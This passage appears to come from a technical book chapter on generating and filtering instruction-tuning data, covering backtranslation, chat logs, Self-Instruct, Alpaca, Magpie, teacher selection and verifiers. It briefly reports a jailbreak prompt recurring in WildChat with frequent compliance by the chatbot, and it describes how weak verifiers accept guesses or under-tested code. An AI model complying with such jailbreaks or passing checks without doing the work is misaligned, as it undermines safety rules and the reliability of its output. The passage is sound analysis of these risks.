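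These filters still miss many problems. An early answer has more time to collect votes than a better one posted a week later, and voters may all share the same mistaken belief. Some good answers also begin with phrases like "As Tom said above", which make no sense without the earlier answer.

On a how-to page, the title can serve as the prompt and the steps as the response. Many pages outside the well-known how-to sites also contain useful instructions. *How2Everything* (2026) extracted 351,000 procedures on 14 topics from about 980,000 general web documents. Such data is good for teaching a model to write instructions, but, like the wikiHow articles in LIMA's experiments, it lacks variety.

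### Writing the prompt for an existing answer

Most good explanations on the internet don't follow a question at all. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta treated such a passage as the response and had a model write the missing prompt. The name comes from machine translation, where developers take good text in the target language and have a model produce the source sentence. The method has five steps:

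1. The researchers started with 3,200 highly ranked English pairs from OpenAssistant. They trained one copy of a base model on them in the normal way, and another copy with each pair reversed, so that it learned to write a prompt from a response.
2. They took about 502,000 passages from popular web pages, each consisting of the text under one heading, after removing duplicates and passages that looked poor.
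3. The reversed model wrote a prompt for each passage.
4. The normal model rated every pair on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only the best.
5. They trained a new model on the OpenAssistant pairs and the selected web pairs, had it rate all the candidates again, and trained the final model on its selection.

In the notation of the SFT loss, the normal model learns $p(r \mid P)$ and the reversed model learns $p(P \mid r)$.

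For example, an appliance shop's website might have a passage explaining how to boil vinegar in a kettle. The reversed model might write "How do I remove limescale from my kettle?", and the pair would get a high rating. If the passage instead listed opening hours and discount codes, the model might write "Tell me about kettles", and that pair should get a low rating. In the actual experiment, 41,821 pairs passed the filter, about one in twelve.

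GPT-4 compared the final model, Humpback, with DaVinci003 on 805 prompts and preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback's answers 83.7% of the time. Two other models trained from the same base model scored lower on this test. LIMA scored 62.7%, and Guanaco, which used 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, scored 71.8%. However, Vicuna, which is about half Humpback's size and learned from conversations with ChatGPT, scored 89.0%.

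Some of Humpback's lead may come from the length of its answers. The selected web passages averaged 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the OpenAssistant responses, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. Human judges broadly agreed with the model judges, but people can favour longer answers too.

The rating step turned out to be essential. When Li and colleagues trained on unrated pairs, adding more of them did not improve the model. With only the highest-rated pairs, the results rose steadily as the set grew. The researchers described the growth with

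$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $w$ is the win rate against DaVinci003, $N$ the number of examples, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. A larger $\alpha$ means that additional examples help more. It was 6.95 for Humpback's data, 4.43 for OpenAssistant's and 2.86 for LIMA's. This is further evidence that quantity can help when the additional examples are both good and varied.

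Fine-tuning on the web pairs alone worked no better than fine-tuning on the OpenAssistant pairs alone, but combining the two worked much better than using either one. This makes sense if the volunteers' answers show how an assistant should write, while the web passages add a wider range of subjects and tasks.

It's less clear that the training added knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, training raised the 65-billion-parameter model's score from 54.8% to 59.0% with no examples in the prompt. But the base model scored 63.4% when given five examples, so training may mainly have made its existing knowledge easier to use. Humpback also failed at unusual formats such as pictures made of text characters.

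### Rewriting the web page

Even an accurate web passage may read badly as an answer, because its author was writing for some other purpose. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, added a step in which Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat rewrote each passage to fit its new prompt. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on different versions of the data, each with 51,200 pairs, and measured its win rate against DaVinci003:

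| Treatment of the web pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Rating and selection only | 87.4% |
| Rewriting only | 90.5% |
| Selection, then rewriting | 91.7% |

Rewriting therefore helped more than selection, and the two worked best together. To test whether the web page still contributes anything when a chatbot rewrites every response, the researchers took 25,600 prompts and had the same chatbot either rewrite the web passage or answer without it. Training on the rewritten passages gave a win rate of 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for training on the chatbot's own answers. The difference is about 21 of the 805 test prompts, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

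*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reverses the order. A model first drafts its own answer to the guessed prompt, then revises it using the web page, combining the draft's natural style with facts from the page. With either order, a model writes the final wording, so the response is no longer simply human text.

### Extracting millions of pairs

Exam sites, textbooks and forums already contain questions with answers, but advertisements and menus surround them. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected these pairs into a set called WebInstruct. They trained a small classifier to recognise pages like those on quiz websites and used OpenAI models to choose promising sites, which gave them 18 million documents. Another model found question-and-answer pairs in about 30% of the documents, around 5 million pairs in total.

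Many of the answers gave only a result, so the researchers had two models clean up the pairs and add the missing reasoning. This produced 10 million examples, probably two versions of most of the original 5 million pairs, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

Training on WebInstruct raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 36% to 68% on school mathematics problems and from 11% to 37% on MATH, a harder test. The researchers had removed pages that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but reworded test questions could still have remained. Training on question-answer pairs from education sites gave better results than using pairs from forums in four of five tests, with the largest gap in school mathematics (58% against 51%).

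People compared 50 refined pairs with the originals to check the added reasoning. They judged that 78% had improved, but that 10% (five pairs) now contained invented material. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would be between 300,000 and 2.2 million examples in the full set. The model improved anyway, which suggests that a large set can be useful despite many errors, at least for mathematics and science.

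By 2026 the number of pairs had passed a billion. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) began with about 18 million real queries from search engines, forums and chat logs. A model turned each query into a template by replacing the specific parts with blanks. For example, "How do I remove limescale from a kettle?" might become "How do I remove [substance] from [object]?" Software then matched the templates to web documents that could fill the blanks and answer the resulting questions.

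At least 80% of each answer had to come directly from the document. To reduce computation, the model marked only the beginning and end of each excerpt, and a program copied the text between them. Another model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the pairs that scored 4 or higher.

Patel and colleagues used this data in place of ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of either the original documents or the question-and-answer pairs made from them. On MixEval, which combines questions from many benchmarks, the score rose from 24% with documents to 33% with pairs. This comparison favours the pairs, because only they teach a model to answer questions. The fairer comparison is with the best competing method that also turned documents into questions and answers, which scored 27%.

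Coverage still depends on where the queries come from. About half of the generated prompts used templates from GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions, and another 27% used templates from Reddit. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, together supplied about 15%. Complex templates were also hard to match with a document, so the method is likely to produce many factual questions and far fewer requests with several constraints, such as the lease summary in Polish.

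### Logs of people talking to chatbots

Chatbot logs contain real requests to an assistant, which are rare on web pages. People write the prompts and a model writes the responses, so the logs are partly human and partly synthetic data.

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and it supplied the training data for Vicuna. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) offered free access to 25 models on their own site, including an arena where users compared two models side by side. The free chatbot behind WildChat was ChatGPT. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compare the three sets:

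| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mean length of a user message | 94 tokens | 70 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Exchanges in English | 92% | 78% | 53% |
| User messages flagged as unsafe | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.1% |

How each site attracted users affects what they typed. ShareGPT has few unsafe messages, perhaps because people chose which conversations to post. LMSYS-Chat-1M consists largely of sessions where people were testing models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in these sessions. The main topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M are coding and software. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, by contrast, 62% of opening prompts asked for creative writing or similar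 help and only 7% for code. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, also shows a large group of WildChat prompts asking for instructions for the image generator Midjourney.

A few heavy users or automated scripts can also distort the logs. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. WildChat's later releases have huge spikes in daily conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. The surge of self-expression among Australian users in June 2025 may also have come from a few heavy users or scripts.

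Despite these distortions, the logs contain requests that a labeler would be unlikely to invent. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) mentions ambiguous requests and messages that switch between languages. Users also paste in long documents, and about 41% of WildChat conversations go beyond one exchange, with follow-up questions and corrections.

Zhao and colleagues tested coverage by training a model on the opening prompts of one dataset and measuring how well it predicted those of another. The model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any model except the one trained on the target dataset itself. WildChat was much larger than most of the other datasets, which may explain part of its advantage.

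The responses in the logs need more caution than the prompts. One widely copied prompt for getting around ChatGPT's safety rules appears 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 IP addresses. An automatic check flagged the chatbot's response as unsafe in 62% of cases. Training on the raw log would therefore give a model thousands of demonstrations of complying with this prompt.

Even so, training on raw logs can produce a reasonable chatbot. Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on WildChat, and the resulting model scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4. A Vicuna model of the same size scored 6.13, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94.

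Zheng and colleagues tested whether the source of the responses matters. They trained one model on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for an open model's answer. The first model scored 6.03 on MT-Bench and the second scored 5.86. The researchers called the second model markedly worse and blamed the open models' answers. Yet they called the first only slightly worse than Vicuna, which scored 6.17, even though the two gaps are nearly the same size. The voted set also had only 19 million tokens, against 33 million for the other, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of answer quality alone.

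However, voters can only pick the better of the answers they are shown, and almost half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. Zheng and colleagues suggested keeping the best prompts from the whole collection and having a stronger model write new answers to them.

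## Generating demonstrations with a stronger model

A model that can write new answers to prompts from chatbot logs can also write the prompts, so a developer needs very little human text to start. Most methods for doing this derive from one published in late 2022, in which GPT-3, rather than a stronger model, wrote the examples for its own training.

### From 175 tasks to 52,000

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, describe a loop that grows a pool of tasks:

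1. The pool starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with one example answer. Of these, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of labels.
2. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model in earlier rounds. It lists them as tasks 1 to 8 under the words "Come up with a series of tasks" and lets GPT-3 continue from task 9. The model stops before task 16, so one call gives at most seven new instructions.
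3. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, after reading 31 examples of such decisions.
4. GPT-3 writes one or more examples for each instruction. For most tasks it writes the input (the text to work on, if the task needs one) and then the answer. For classification it writes the label first and then an input to match.
5. The program drops bad and repetitive results, adds the surviving instructions to the pool and returns to step 2.

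Classification tasks need the reverse order because GPT-3 otherwise tends to write inputs that all have the same label. For example, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences.

To find near-duplicates, the program uses ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. If two instructions have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed) has $\ell$ words, then

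$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

The program keeps a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against everything already in the pool.

Suppose one of the eight sampled instructions is "Suggest three names for a bakery", and GPT-3 continues the list with five more:

| New instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Suggest three names for a new bakery | Dropped: it shares six words with the seed, so the score is 12/13, or 0.92 |
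| Write a slogan for a bakery | Kept: it shares three words, so the score is 6/12, or 0.50 |
| Draw a picture of a wedding cake | Dropped: "picture" is on a list of words for things a text model can't handle |
| Decide whether a restaurant review is positive or negative | Kept as classification: GPT-3 writes "negative" and a complaint about cold soup, then "positive" and some praise |
| Give me three ideas for what to call my bread shop | Kept: it shares only "three" and "for", so the score is 4/17, or 0.24 |

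This round adds three instructions to the pool and four demonstrations to the training set. The last instruction only rephrases the seed, but it passes because the program compares wording rather than meaning.

The full run produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part of the example was right in 54%. If that sample is typical, the set contains nearly 40,000 faulty demonstrations.

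Training on it still helped GPT-3 a great deal. On 119 language tasks, scored by the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an InstructGPT version trained on human demonstrations. But the low starting score makes the gain look larger than it was. T5, a much smaller base model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 with no such training, while GPT-3 rambled and failed to stop. Much of the improvement was therefore probably in answering and then stopping, which a model can learn even from wrong answers in the right format.

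The researchers also wrote 252 practical requests, such as emails and social media posts, and rated the answers themselves. On these requests, the model came within 5 percentage points of that InstructGPT version, and the gains from adding instructions nearly levelled off after 16,000. Having text-davinci-003 (the DaVinci003 of earlier comparisons) rewrite every answer helped more than adding instructions, and the resulting model did about 10% better.

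### Alpaca and the $600 chatbot

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, generated all their demonstrations with text-davinci-003. They kept the 175 human-written tasks but simplified the rest of the procedure. According to Stanford's notes on the code, each call to the model produced 20 instructions, classification tasks were handled like any others, and each instruction got one example. This produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, or less than a cent each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

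Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, which surprised the team and many others. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, tied the release to what he had called a "Stable Diffusion moment", after the image generator that many people experimented with once they could run it themselves. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, saw the low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Alpaca*, one commenter hoped that synthetic datasets that "drift away from humanity" would not replace most human text.

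The evidence that Alpaca matched its teacher was weak. With 179 decisions, its true share of wins could plausibly be between 43% and 58%, and the test covered only single requests. Taori and colleagues themselves reported that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did. It also gave outdated facts, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it stopped being in 1974. But the data was cheap to generate, which made this method an obvious choice for any group with a small budget.

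### Making prompts harder

A model that continues a list of simple tasks mostly writes more simple tasks. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing prompts to make them a little more demanding. Five of its six operations make a prompt harder. Applied to the bakery request, they might give:

- **An added constraint:** no name may have more than ten letters.
- **More depth:** the answer must also explain what each name would suggest to a passer-by.
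- **More detail:** the bakery becomes a sourdough bakery opposite a primary school.
- **More reasoning:** the answer must compare the names on two criteria and pick one.
- **A more complicated input:** the prompt includes a table of rival bakeries.

The sixth operation produces a new, rarer prompt from the same field, such as a request for the label on a jar of sourdough starter. The rewriting prompts limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 additional words, because training on a set of extremely complex requests would harm the model's performance on ordinary ones.

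The researchers started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds, applying one randomly chosen operation to each instruction per round. They ended up with 250,000 instructions, which ChatGPT also answered. A filter rejected rewrites that added nothing, along with any whose answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words. The second rule removes prompts that ChatGPT can't answer, so ChatGPT's ability limits how hard the set can get. It also removes short refusals, which a developer would need to supply separately.

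To test the prompts, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of these examples and compared it with Vicuna, which was trained on about as many ShareGPT conversations. ChatGPT wrote the answers in both sets, so this is a reasonable comparison of generated prompts with real ones. Human judges gave the new model a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the researchers' test, but only 3.8 points higher on the test from Vicuna's developers. The researchers' test included many more hard prompts, and this method should help most on those.

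The researchers also report that prompts became harder with each round, but they used ChatGPT, which had written the prompts, to rate the difficulty. On the hardest test prompts, people preferred the new model to ChatGPT by 42.9% to 35.0%, while GPT-4 as judge favoured ChatGPT.

Evol-Instruct is well suited to filling gaps like the multi-constraint editing requests described earlier, but it needs different rules for different fields. Asking for a faster algorithm, for example, makes sense for code but not for conversation. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model to adapt the rules too. The model lists ways to complicate a given prompt, plans a rewrite, carries it out and reviews the result.

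### Bringing in variety from outside

Rewritten examples can't differ very much from the seed tasks they came from, and researchers are slow to replace the seeds. *REFINE-AF* (2025) still began with the 175 tasks that a group of labmates wrote in 2022. One solution is to put something different into every generation prompt.

For code, each prompt can be based on a different real program. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) takes Python functions from a public collection and has a base model list the programming concepts in each. The model then writes a new task using those concepts, with a randomly chosen difficulty level and program type.

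For general requests, the prompt to the stronger model can include a description of a person. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave a model huge numbers of web pages and asked who would be likely to read or write each one. A page about injections for children, for example, yields a paediatric nurse. To include people who leave little trace on the web, the researchers also asked the model who was close to each persona, and repeated this up to six steps away. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child. After removing descriptions that were more than 90% similar, they had 1,015,863,523 personas.

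Almost any generation prompt can include a persona. If the persona for a maths problem is a moving company driver, the model writes about a truck that gets 20 miles to the gallon, has a 15-gallon tank and must make three deliveries. If the persona is a chemist, the model writes about the rate at which a compound decomposes.

The Decoder reports that the researchers generated 1.07 million maths problems this way, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 64.9% on MATH, the test of harder problems mentioned earlier, matching a version of GPT-4 Turbo. That is an excellent result for the method as a whole, but isolating the effect of the personas would take a comparison with a million problems generated without them. Personas change the subject of a problem, but they may not change the skill it requires. The driver's question requires multiplying 20 by 15 and comparing the result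 with a sum, and a baker's or farmer's question could require the same arithmetic.

Developers have adopted persona prompting anyway. About 285,000 demonstrations in the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 set, nearly a third of the total, came from persona prompts for maths, code and following precise instructions. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists Nemotron-Personas-USA, which has a million synthetic personas of Americans, among the largest public persona collections as of August 2026.

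### Sampling prompts from a finished assistant

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, generated prompts without any seed prompts. They gave Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned assistant, only the chat-template marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued with something a user might type, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest. They then gave the prompt back to the model in the normal way and saved its answer.

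It's a little surprising that this works, because SFT usually gives prompt tokens no weight in the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model remembers the distribution of prompts anyway. Generating the prompts also takes very little compute. For three million examples from the 8-billion-parameter model, the prompts took 1.55 hours on four chips and the answers took 50 hours.

The researchers trained the Llama 3 8B base model on various datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo's answers compete with the results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. The win rates below adjust for the length of the answers:

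| Training data | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, run with Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6% |
| Magpie, from the 8B model, unfiltered | 300,000 | 22.0% |
| Magpie, from the 70B model, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% |
| Meta's own training of Llama 3 8B Instruct | over 10 million | 22.9% |

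Part of Magpie's lead must come from its answers, since Llama 3 models wrote them and older models wrote those in ShareGPT and WildChat. The Self-Instruct row is the most useful comparison because it also used a Llama 3 model. It scored only a third as high as Magpie's unfiltered data, which suggests that the prompts matter a lot, although the Magpie set was three times as large, which may explain some of the gap. Evol-Instruct scored slightly below ShareGPT here, so its earlier win over real conversations doesn't seem to hold for every base model and test.

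Magpie's coverage depends on which prompts the assistant model tends to generate. More than half of the prompts from the 70B model seek information, and few require much reasoning. On school maths problems, the model trained on the best Magpie set got 47.9% right, against 71.7% for Meta's version. The researchers produced 150,000 maths, code and reasoning examples by describing a specialised assistant in the system message, and adding these raised the Magpie-trained model's score to 63.1%. Less than 1% of the data was potentially harmful, so it contains almost no material for teaching refusals.

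### Aiming at the student's weak points

None of these methods takes account of what the student already knows. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, generate data in rounds and let the student's weaknesses decide what comes next:

1. The student answers a set of existing questions.
2. A program scores each answer and selects the 1,000 questions that look hardest for the student.
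3. The teacher, usually GPT-4o, writes a new question modelled on each selected one, then works out an answer.
4. The developer adds these to the training data from earlier rounds, trains a fresh copy of the student on all of it, and returns to step 1.

The simplest score is the SFT loss calculated on the student's own answer. It is high when the student gave low probabilities to the words it wrote, so it measures uncertainty rather than error. The researchers also had the correct answers, but using the loss on those worked less well. Asking GPT-4o to grade each student answer was more expensive, and the results were no better and often worse.

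For the same number of generated examples, this approach gave better accuracy than producing the whole set in advance. The researchers tested it with four small models on four sets of maths and logic problems. They also found that the teacher's new questions were similar in difficulty to the seed questions. The method depends on this, because choosing hard seeds would be pointless if they produced easy questions. It is less clear how the method would work for open-ended requests, where a student model's uncertainty may only reflect that many different answers are good.

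### Choosing the teacher

Xu, Jiang and colleagues, who also created Magpie, tested whether stronger models make better teachers in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024). They had 20 models each answer the same 100,000 prompts, then trained five small base models on the answers. The table shows results for one of these students, a 4-billion-parameter Llama model, scored by its average win rate on two tests with GPT-4 models as judges.

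| Teacher | Student's score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.2 |

GPT-4 ranked last as a teacher, even with GPT-4 as the judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that its shorter answers were to blame. If so, the ranking reflects the judge's preference for longer answers more than GPT-4's quality as a teacher. The comparisons within model families are more convincing. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B. But the largest Qwen2.5 model was one of the two best teachers overall, so smaller models aren't always better teachers.

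The proposed explanation is compatibility: an answer helps less if it is too far from what the student would write. Xu and colleagues compare it to giving a university textbook to a primary school pupil. Students did better with teachers from their own family, and the best teacher for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma base model was its own instruction-tuned version. To predict a teacher's value without training a student, they combine quality and distance:

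$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score a reward model gives the teacher's answers, $L$ is the base model's average loss on them, and $\beta$ sets how much distance counts. With $\beta = 3$, a teacher with a score of 10 and a loss of 1.2 gets 2.17. A teacher with a score of 9 and a loss of 0.9 gets 2.43, so the developer should choose it even though its answers are slightly worse.

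This formula ranked the teachers with an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the students' actual results, compared with 0.87 for the same reward model without the loss term. The experiment therefore supports the idea that compatibility matters, but the loss adds very little to a good measure of quality.

Xu and colleagues did not test maths or complex reasoning. The OpenThoughts project, which builds open datasets of worked solutions, found a similar result in those areas in 2025. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 did better on some of the target tests. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) found that smaller models were also better at writing prompts. A developer choosing a teacher should probably train a small student on a few thousand answers from each candidate and compare the results on the tasks that matter.

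In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, the teacher corrects answers that the student wrote itself, so the training data is as close as possible to the student's own output. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, explains the appeal with a result from robotics-style imitation learning. If a student errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while following the teacher's path, its expected total error over $L$ steps on its own can grow as fast as $\epsilon L^2$, because one mistake leads to situations that the training never covered. Learning from corrections to its own attempts can reduce this to $\epsilon L$. For a 1,000-token answer, the difference is a factor of 1,000, though Lambert treats the result as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. Qwen3 and GLM-5 also used some form of teacher-student distillation.

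### The move into industry

Large developers were using generated data extensively by 2024. NVIDIA reported that over 98% of the data it used after pretraining for Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half for comparisons. SFT had two stages, the first with about 800,000 coding examples and the second with 200,000 examples of mixed tasks. NVIDIA's first teacher was Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller open model. The student trained on its output surpassed it and became the teacher for the next round, so a teacher's ability does not always limit a student with a stronger base model.

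For Llama 3, also in 2024, Meta built most of its SFT data by pairing prompts from people with answers from the model. It added generated examples for particular skills, including more than 2.7 million for coding. The 8B and 70B models improved considerably when they were trained on code from a larger model. But training the 405B model on its own code did not help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta ran the programs and used the results to catch mistakes.

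Generated sets have also grown much faster in tokens than in examples. The first three token totals below are Lambert's rough figures, and the last is the estimate given earlier:

| Dataset | Year | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | about 10 million |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | about 1 million | about 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 2025 | over 1 million | about 10 billion |
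| Nemotron 3 Ultra, first SFT stage | 2026 | – | about 70 billion |

The average Alpaca example has about 190 tokens, while the average OpenThoughts 3 example has several thousand because its answers include long reasoning. Few people could write answers that long at an affordable price. Lambert concludes that synthetic data has "largely won" for SFT, since strong models now write better answers than most people can write at scale.

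### Generated agent sessions

Demonstrations for agents are even longer and harder to collect from people, because each one records a series of actions. In 2025, Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, described how it generated them for its open model Kimi K2. It gathered more than 3,000 real tools from public code repositories and used models to create over 20,000 more. It then generated agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks for them and success criteria for each task.

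Suppose the task is to move a train booking. One model plays a customer who wants to travel on Friday and will pay no more than €20 extra, but mentions the limit only if asked. The teacher plays the agent, with one tool for searching trains and another for changing bookings. A third model simulates the tools by returning a list of trains, keeping track of which seats are taken and occasionally reporting an error. After the agent has changed the booking, a judge checks the session against the criteria, which are that the agent asked about the price, chose a Friday train and confirmed the change. Only successful sessions go into the training set, with the agent's messages and tool calls as the responses to imitate.

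Simulated tools are cheap, and developers can make them fail in any way they want. But a simulated tool may accept a request that the real booking system would reject, and the student would learn a call that doesn't work. Moonshot used actual programs and tests for coding, where the real environment is easy to run.

By 2026 some developers were generating corrections as well as whole sessions. According to Lambert, the software company Cursor had the model behind its Composer 2.5 coding agent review records of its own attempts against a list of common bugs, then used the written feedback as additional guidance in training.

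### The work left for people

Most of these pipelines still start with human writing. People wrote Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks, the 21 worked examples in *SelfCodeAlign*'s prompts and Evol-Instruct's rewriting rules, and real users typed the queries in the chat logs. A small amount of this writing can influence a huge dataset, so a kind of task missing from the seeds can also be missing from hundreds of thousands of examples.

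People also decide what counts as a good answer. Lambert considers them still essential for the hardest reasoning problems, for test questions and their correct answers, and for much of the comparison data, which the leading laboratories still guard as a competitive advantage. This fits the market for experts described earlier, where clients pay for problems that their models can't solve. Someone also has to read a sample of the output to find faults. A researcher who checked 200 Self-Instruct examples found faults in nearly half of them.

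### What one generated example costs

If a call uses $n_{\text{in}}$ input tokens and $n_{\text{out}}$ output tokens at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, and the developer keeps a share $q$ of the results, each usable example costs

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{q}$$

In December 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3, and the Self-Instruct data cost about $600. That is about $7 per 1,000 examples, or $13 per 1,000 if only examples without faults are counted. Magpie's data, generated with open models on rented chips, cost far less, at $0.12 per 1,000 examples with the 8B model and $1.10 with the 70B model.

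For more recent models, list prices in December 2025 were $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens for DeepSeek's V3.2, and $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An ordinary demonstration might take 1,100 input tokens, mostly sample tasks shown to the model when it writes the prompt, and 700 output tokens for the prompt and answer. An agent session might have 40 steps, with the model reading an average of 15,000 tokens of earlier conversation and writing 400 tokens at each step.

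| | Input tokens | Output tokens | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstration | 1,100 | 700 | $0.0006 | $0.023 |
| Agent session | 600,000 | 16,000 | $0.17 | $3.40 |

If the developer keeps half of the ordinary demonstrations, each one kept costs between 0.12 and 4.6 cents, compared with an estimated $3.50 for a human-written InstructGPT demonstration. Agent sessions fail more often, and if only one in four is usable, each usable session costs between $0.70 and $13.60. Discounts for text the model has recently read could remove most of the input cost.

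At these prices, even a little human checking can cost more than generation. If an expert paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes checking one ordinary demonstration in every hundred, that adds about 8 cents to the average cost per demonstration, nearly twice the cost of generating one with the most expensive teacher.

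## Checking generated answers before training on them

Because human checking is expensive, developers do most of the checking with automatic verifiers. The basic method is rejection sampling. A model generates several answers to a prompt, a verifier checks each one, and only the accepted answers go into the training set.

### The arithmetic of rejection sampling

Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem 30% of the time and the verifier is perfect. The chance that eight independent tries all fail is $0.7^8$, or about 6%. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is

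$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which here is about 94%. Only 30% of the tries yield an accepted answer, so each one costs about 3.3 times as much as a single try.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and it judges 1,000 answers from the same teacher:

| | Answers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 285 |
| Wrong | 700 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 355 |

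About 20% of the accepted answers are wrong (70 of 355), twice the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. If $s$ is the share of right answers it accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones, the error rate after filtering is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. If the teacher solves a problem 90% of the time, only about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it solves the problem 5% of the time, two-thirds are wrong. A verifier that does well on an ordinary mix of problems may therefore accept more wrong answers than right ones on the hardest problems.

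### Verifiers and how to fool them

The cheapest way to check a generated answer is to compare its final result with a known one. This works for mathematics and other questions with short, definite answers. A plain text comparison would reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2", so DeepSeek used algebra software to compare expressions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). But matching can't detect bad reasoning or a lucky guess that reaches the right answer. On a question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time. If a teacher model can solve 10% of such questions and guesses on the rest, more than two-thirds of the accepted answers are guesses.

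Tests can verify code, but only for the cases they cover. A program that crashes on an empty list will pass if no test includes one. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 problems from two programming competition sites that don't publish their tests, and had a model write programs to generate tests for them. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that caught known faulty submissions. Most everyday programming tasks don't come with the correct and faulty solutions this method requires.

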